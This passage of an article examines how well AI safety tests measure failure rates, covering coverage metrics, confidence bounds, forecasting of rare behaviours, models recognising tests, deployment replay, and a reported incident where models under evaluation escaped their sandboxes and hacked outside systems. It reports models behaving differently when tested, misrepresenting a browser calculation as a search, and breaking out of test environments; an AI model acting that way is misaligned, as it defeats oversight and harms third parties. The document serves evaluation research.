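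The large numbers are less reliable. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which count because a model could answer them wrongly. The labelling model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for a test of expert knowledge. Experts checked only 30 questions from that benchmark.

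Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions into broader risks, and counted 88.2% of them as relevant to "harmful manipulation". Nearly all of those questions qualified because the grouping treats hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. The 642 questions that directly address manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3% of the total. Coverage figures can therefore vary widely depending on how reviewers match questions to risks.

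### Does wider coverage find more failures?

Some researchers measure coverage inside the model rather than against a list. In its simplest form, *neuron coverage* is the share of a model's artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. The researchers hope that tests that activate more of the network will expose more errors.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined seven versions of this measure on language models. Altered texts that made a model answer wrongly added only 0.32% more coverage than altered texts that didn't, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. The measures were better at detecting variety. More varied test sets had higher coverage in 26 of 33 configurations, as did sets with a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test creation produced 4.56% more inputs that caused errors.

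*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the more encouraging result that neuron coverage differed significantly between ordinary requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's protections). A detector based on neuron activity told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy, which could help developers spot attacks. But a jailbreak may cause unusual neuron activity whether or not it works, so the result doesn't show that tests with higher coverage find more failures.

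Neither study measured how well the tests covered different harms. Ren and colleagues also used small, older models on tasks such as sorting news stories. Neuron coverage requires access to a model's internals. For closed models, *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) instead selects varied inputs and measures how early in the test sequence failures appear.

Software testing offers indirect evidence. *Code coverage* is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Larger sets run more code and also find more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) held the number of tests fixed and found that coverage was only weakly related to finding faults. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real bugs in Python programs. Tests written by a language model with relevant context found faults at four times the rate of general-purpose human tests, though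 both covered about the same amount of code.

A test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites chosen for high coverage triggered a moderate share of the faults in AI-written code but detected few of them. In a safety test, detection depends on the judge, so adding categories of harm achieves little if the judge misses the harmful responses.

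Covering a better list does seem to help tests find faults. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how many of the requirements in a programming request the tests check. Requirements are closer to a list of harms than lines of code are. Sets of tests with higher coverage tended to find more faults, even when the number of tests was held fixed. When a language model wrote additional tests, those guided by requirements found 31 faults on one benchmark and 28 on another that tests guided by code coverage missed. Tests guided by code coverage found 4 and 5 faults that those guided by requirements missed.

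Software testing is only a partial analogy for safety testing. A program has a known number of lines, and a programming request states what the program should do, but nobody has a complete specification of safe behaviour. Testers can also check whether a line of code has run, whereas they can't try every possible request in a category of harm. The software results make it plausible that spreading prompts over a good list of categories finds more kinds of failure than concentrating them on a few, but they can't show how many more. Researchers could measure the difference by drawing equally large sets of prompts from one pool, some spread over many categories and others over few, and counting the distinct failures each set finds, but none of these studies did so.

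### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts their methods to software testing. The methods rely on the rarest discoveries because these provide the most information about what remains unseen.

Suppose a red team has made 100 successful attacks and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once. If we pick one of the 100 attacks at random, there is a 4% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 99. The chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new kind is therefore also about 4%. In general, the Good-Turing estimator of this chance is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of successful attacks. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out that the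 estimator needs no assumptions about how common the different species are.

Estimating the total number of kinds also requires *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice. If *S* is the number found so far, the formula that Böhme uses, known as Chao1, is

estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For the red team, that is 12 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 16, so roughly four kinds remain unseen.

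To see why this works, suppose every rare kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. If *a* kinds go unseen, about *a*λ should appear once and *a*λ²/2 twice by chance. Squaring the first number and dividing by twice the second gives the number unseen, *a*. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more will be unseen than the formula gives, so 16 is best read as a minimum.

About 96% of further successes would be of a familiar kind, but a quarter of all kinds may still be unknown. The 96% figure is therefore not very reassuring if one of the unknown kinds is catastrophic.

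Böhme tried the method on six programs, using software that generates huge numbers of test inputs and treating each path through a program as a species. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, the software had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Many paths did remain after 12 hours, as the early estimate indicated, but that estimate was about 18% too high.

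One source of error is that the software builds on inputs that have already reached new code. In the same test, it had run 70.5% of the program's code after 10 minutes. Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Human attackers also build on what works, and one new trick can expose a whole group of failures.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for red-team data. The main difficulty is deciding when two failures are of the same kind. If the red team in the example split one kind seen twice into two different kinds, the estimated total would rise from 16 to 31. If it merged two of the kinds seen once, the total would fall to about 12. A judge's false alarms could also look like rare kinds of failure and inflate the estimate.

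Even a good estimate would cover only the failures that the same attackers would eventually find using the same methods. Böhme's results likewise apply only to inputs that the software can generate. A team that attacks only in English learns nothing about failures in Hindi, and narrow instructions limit both the search and the estimate.

Researchers could test the method on existing data, such as the published set of 38,961 red-team attacks. They would sort the successful attacks by kind, use a random half to predict how many new kinds the other half contains, and compare the prediction with the actual number.

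## How many clean tests show that a failure is rare?

If a red team tests a model 300 times for one kind of failure and never sees it, the team can calculate how common the failure might still be. Mathematical proof supports this calculation, whereas most of the evidence on other design choices comes from comparing one setting with another. Researchers still need to test whether real evaluations meet the proof's assumptions.

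### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *np* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

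| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 95% means that testers who calculate such bounds will be wrong at most 5% of the time in the long run. It doesn't mean that this particular model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

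A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Ruling out that failure rate takes about 30,000 clean tests, which may be practical for short prompts but not for agents that work on a task for hours.

Tests of agents often have very few runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a preregistered study of damage done by AI agents, several tasks had eight runs and no damage. For each of them, the study's 95% interval for the damage rate extends up to 36.9%. The formula above gives 31.2% because it puts the entire 5% error probability at the upper end, while the study's interval divides it between both ends. On another task, the same model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs. If its true rate there is 25%, a single run would show no damage 75% of the time, and eight runs would all show no damage 10% of the time.

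### When the tests resemble each other

Red teams often write one prompt and then vary it. If a model refuses the original, it will probably refuse most of the variations too, so each variation adds less information than a prompt based on a new idea would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. Suppose the prompts come in families of *m*, and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ. Each prompt then shares some of its random variation with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by

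design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose 300 prompts come in 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. For a rare failure, this means that when one prompt in a family causes the failure, each of the others has roughly an even chance of causing it too. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 300/5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.5% instead of 1%.

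*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 paper by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent tests is only a rough method. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. In this example, that model lowers the bound to about 3.4%. But with the same correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 5.0% if a few families fail on about half of their prompts and the others never fail. The 5.5% is therefore a cautious approximation, and a more exact figure requires knowing how failures cluster.

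Testers can't calculate the correlation from a clean test because, with no failures, the results don't vary. They have to use an estimate from another model or an earlier version, or assume a high value to be safe.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of clustering on three capability benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The fourth column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the third column.

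| Benchmark | Questions and groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 in 588 groups | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 in 250 groups | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 in 1,045 groups | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

If the groups within each benchmark were equal in size, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so 0.5 is realistic but high. However, the benchmarks test reading and mathematics, and variations on a jailbreak may be either more alike or less alike than questions about the same passage.

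Repeating a prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur examines, covers 328 prompts with five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response that the scoring method rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. The interval doesn't apply to the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, because Anthropic counted prompts, and one of the four produced harmful text in about half of its responses.

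Repeating questions also has a limited benefit. In a worked example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so only adding new questions can reduce it.

### A clean benchmark against a single failure

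The upper bound shows which failure rates are still possible, but not how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. To measure that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The table gives this ratio for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

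| Failure rates compared | A clean result favours | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | the lower rate, by 13.7 to 1 | the lower rate, by 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | the lower rate, by 3.7 to 1 | the lower rate, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | the lower rate, by 1.3 to 1 | the higher rate, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | the lower rate, by 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, by 1.9 to 1 |

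A clean result is stronger evidence than one failure in the first two rows and weaker in the last two. With *n* prompts, they are equally strong when the higher rate is about ln 2/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts.

Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The mathematics is right, but the comparison is easy to misread. In the first row, the two hypotheses predict about five failures and about three, so a single failure is fewer than either predicts and counts in the model's favour. A clean result is stronger evidence there only because it favours the model more. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

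The comparison also concerns how often a model fails. One reproducible failure still shows that the model can produce that output, so a developer can't use clean results on 520 prompts to dismiss a working recipe for a weapon.

The boundary between Kaur's two regimes depends on how many tests are feasible. With a limit of 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can favour the lower rate by at least 2 to 1 only if the higher rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Testers can calculate in advance how many prompts they need above that boundary. Below it, no feasible benchmark provides even that much evidence, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

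How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean result has to favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Kaur assumed these failure rates for illustration, and the true rates for the most dangerous kinds of output are largely unknown.

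Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more data. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability requires about 3,700 prompts for each model, while 299 clean prompts are enough to put the 95% upper bound at 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, testers would detect the fall only 23% of the time. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each, which reduces noise when the models tend to fail on the same questions.

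### A fixed scoring rule and independent tests

These results assume that tests are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter judge counts more responses as failures, which raises the failure rate, so a benchmark of the same size may be large enough to provide useful evidence about it. Kaur's limit applies to the failure rate under whichever scoring rule is used.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses some failures. If the judge catches a share *t* of failures, the bound on the real rate is the calculated bound divided by *t*. HarmBench's judge caught 27 of the 48 successful attacks in the human-labelled comparison described earlier. At that rate, 300 responses with no flagged failures would be consistent with a real failure rate of up to about 1.8%, instead of 1%.

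Another assumption is that the prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. Miller explicitly treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an unseen and unlimited population. Benchmark designers rarely choose questions that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and only 7.0% used it for all of them. For hand-picked prompts, the bound applies to a larger set of prompts picked in the same way, and it may be impossible to say what that set contains.

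### Attackers who adapt

An expert attacker bases each prompt on the response to the last one, so 100 prompts from one attacker are not 100 independent tests. Kaur treats the whole campaign as a single test. A second test requires a new campaign by a different attacker who has no information from the first. By the formula above, after five clean campaigns, the next one could still have a 45% chance of succeeding.

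A few campaigns can nevertheless provide strong evidence if they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against unacceptable models 90% of the time (*q*₁) and acceptable models 10% of the time (*q*₀), one failed campaign favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. But if the campaign succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, five failed campaigns in a row favour the acceptable model by only about 7.6 to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on both *q*₁ and *q*₀, and an attack success rate gives only one of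 them.

Kaur made up these rates to show how the formula works. To measure *q*₁, testers need a model that is known to have the dangerous ability, such as the password-locked models used to test elicitation. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Few developers publish *q*₁, though Kaur notes that they routinely build suitable models.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

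Pass-or-fail results discard information. Two prompts may both get a refusal even though one would produce harmful output once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses these differences in probability to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test.

They first estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, by sampling many responses or reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. These scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

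Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the set sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

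Those two figures imply that the worst 28% of forecasts missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

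Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also predicted whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

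They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each prompt gets a single response. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, just as repeated attempts raise an attack success rate. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The method supports stronger conclusions from a small sample than the rule of three does because it also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but popular models receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and the study doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be in that case.

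### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact share is uncertain because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and most of the benchmarks measure capabilities rather than safety. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 94% came with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but this was usually a disclaimer, and designers typically reported a single figure with no confidence interval.

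Developers' own reports have similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. None of the reports described how much the tests depended on each other. The newest of the nine dates from May 2025, so reporting practices may have changed since then.

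In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a failure is rare in use concerns that wider population. Evaluators should decide which accuracy they are estimating, because two AI models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

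NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's capability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. They require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. A second document, on running automated benchmarks, was a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

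Standard error bars don't work for a clean result. The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is zero when *s* is zero. An evaluator who applies it to 300 clean tests would report a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0, but the exact bound is about 1%. Kaur recommends publishing the exact bound, the number of tests, what counted as one test and an estimate of how closely the tests are related.

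Researchers could check these bounds in practice by taking a large pool of prompts on which they have measured a model's failure rate, drawing many small test sets from it the way benchmark designers do, and counting how often the 95% bound is at or above the known rate. If that happened much less than 95% of the time, the problem would be the sampling or the independence assumption, since the formula is proven.

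## Do test results carry over to real use?

A bound on a failure rate applies to prompts like those in the test, but a release decision depends on how the model will handle prompts that users haven't written yet. *Predictive validity* is how well a result recorded before release forecasts a model's behaviour afterwards. Without it, a test can still reveal a weakness, but its score is a poor guide to how often that weakness will matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour, and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

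To measure predictive validity, a developer has to write down a forecast of the model's failure rate before release and fix a rule for what counts as a failure. After release, it applies the same rule to a random sample of real use and compares the observed failure rate with the forecast. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the previous model's failure rate.

Few developers have published comparisons of test results with real use, and such comparisons are difficult in practice. Companies already track clicks and retention, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these data can't confirm claims about alignment. Developers also tend to fix or withhold a model that fails badly, so nobody observes whether the predicted outcome would have occurred. For weapons risks, nobody wants to wait for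 real harm, so trials with human participants have to substitute for real-world evidence.

### Whether models recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. They report the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect sorting.

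Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first dedicated benchmark for this, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine leading models reached 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. These scores also depend on design choices, since using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude as more real than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a study that mixes sources partly measures writing style.

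Test format also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell tests from real requests. Of these, 24 did better than chance, with a top score of 0.714. The top score fell to 0.622 when the prompts included casually worded tests and real requests worded like exam questions. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which suggests that it had mostly been recognising exam format. Even that is a problem for testers, because a test result may not carry over if the model is reacting to a format that users rarely use.

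A model that can tell it is being tested when asked may also not notice this unprompted. To check for unprompted noticing, testers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

If a model doesn't remark on being tested, that proves little about whether it has noticed, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges about its own use of this measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal inside six open models that separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses did.

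### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model takes a share *a* of test prompts and a share *b* of real prompts to be tests, and that doing so raises its refusal rate by *d*. If the prompts are otherwise alike, the test overstates refusal in real use by

(*a* − *b*) × *d*

If *a* is 80%, *b* is 5% and *d* is 20 percentage points, the error is 15 percentage points. If *d* is zero, there is no error, however good the model is at spotting tests. Studies of whether models recognize tests don't measure *d*, and the evidence on *d* is mixed.

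*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports some of the largest differences. Zhuang and Aranguri sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they provoked the most remarks about testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it made no such remark, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap between the first and last figures from 45 points to 35.

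These are correlations, and a model already likely to refuse may mention a test as one of its reasons. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between two of the sentences, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence made the model more compliant. The experiment is evidence that such thoughts can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show in which direction.

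Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this question in 2025 while training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). According to Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about being tested made the models take fewer covert actions. Part of the improvement after training may therefore come from models recognising the test. Heidari and colleagues also cite one study in which such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and another in which it had little effect on several open models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%.

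A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, found that such a notice reduced the bias in almost all the models that received it. But Nayan and colleagues' results show why experiments need more than one kind of notice. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real. If models were cautious because they believed they were being tested, the second notice should have raised compliance. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes models more careful.

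Researchers can also intervene inside a model to suppress its recognition of tests, then observe how it behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) did this by fixing the activity of 5,000 neurons linked to remarks about testing. The remarks almost disappeared, and in the model QwQ-32B refusals fell too. But the loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of that fall, and about half of it arose because the same neurons directly promote refusal. A developer who uses this method to learn how a model behaves outside tests may therefore remove some of its refusal training and make the model look less safe than it is.

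Models may also change their behaviour without showing it in their reasoning. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though they made no remarks about being tested.

It is well established that leading models can often recognise tests. The effect of this on their behaviour ranges from almost nothing to tens of points, depending on the model and the test, so testers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This was reasonable without an estimate of *d* for that model.

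### Replaying real conversations

One way around the problem is to test models on what users actually write. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI to forecast a new model's failures, then checked the forecasts against real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted failures in 20 categories, first in these replacements and later in real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

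They compared this replay method with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led to bad responses, which OpenAI uses in its safety reports. Four examples show how differently the set and real use can behave:

| New model and its predecessor | Type of failure | Challenging Prompts | Replay (per 100,000) | Real use (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 after GPT-5 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
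| GPT-5.2 after GPT-5.1 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 after GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 after GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In the third row, failures on Challenging Prompts disappeared while failures in real use hardly changed. In the fourth row, there were no failures on Challenging Prompts even though failures in real use increased fivefold.

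In 13 cases, a real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any of its prompts. Without those three cases, replay was correct in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, which is a much weaker basis for preferring replay.

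Replay also estimates the failure rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

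The formal test of the forecasts is less favourable. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. After release, it improved the method and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later found and corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. For each stage, the table gives the *p*-value, which is the probability of an advantage at least this large if replay were no better than the alternative.

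| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts OpenAI made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the final result against Challenging Prompts isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They found no evidence that replay beats assuming that nothing will change.

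Replay came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But choosing categories because they changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and a developer can't know before release which categories will change.

Another limitation is that the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of the failures of some kind, both measured rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The data also exclude business customers and software that connects directly to the models. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so replay can't replace tests for rare but catastrophic failures.

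Replayed conversations seem realistic. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. But Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so they probably don't look much like tests either. Any advantage replay has over them is therefore more likely to come from sampling ordinary conversations than from looking less like a test.

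Forecast accuracy depends on which conversations are replayed. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Replaying WildChat still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers without access to a company's data could use it for a rough forecast.

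Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and networks they acted on have since changed. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a second model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. But Williams and colleagues checked the failure rates only by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4. They forecast rates for its successor, GPT-5.5, but don't report how often the failures then occurred.

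Ivanov, a researcher who builds lifelike tests for scheming, likewise claims to have made them indistinguishable from production data. That would remove one reason test results can be misleading. Finding out whether such tests predict behaviour better would still require counts of that behaviour in real use.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

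The behaviour had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The earlier runs therefore contained useful information about what the models might do, but they didn't provide a measured risk of an attack on an outside company.

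Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the signs from May.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At both companies, the failure lay in the models' behaviour and in the test environment, which did not keep them away from real systems.

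The incidents show that agents under test can do real damage, but they are weak evidence about released products. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI says that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If so, the tests showed how the models behave with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

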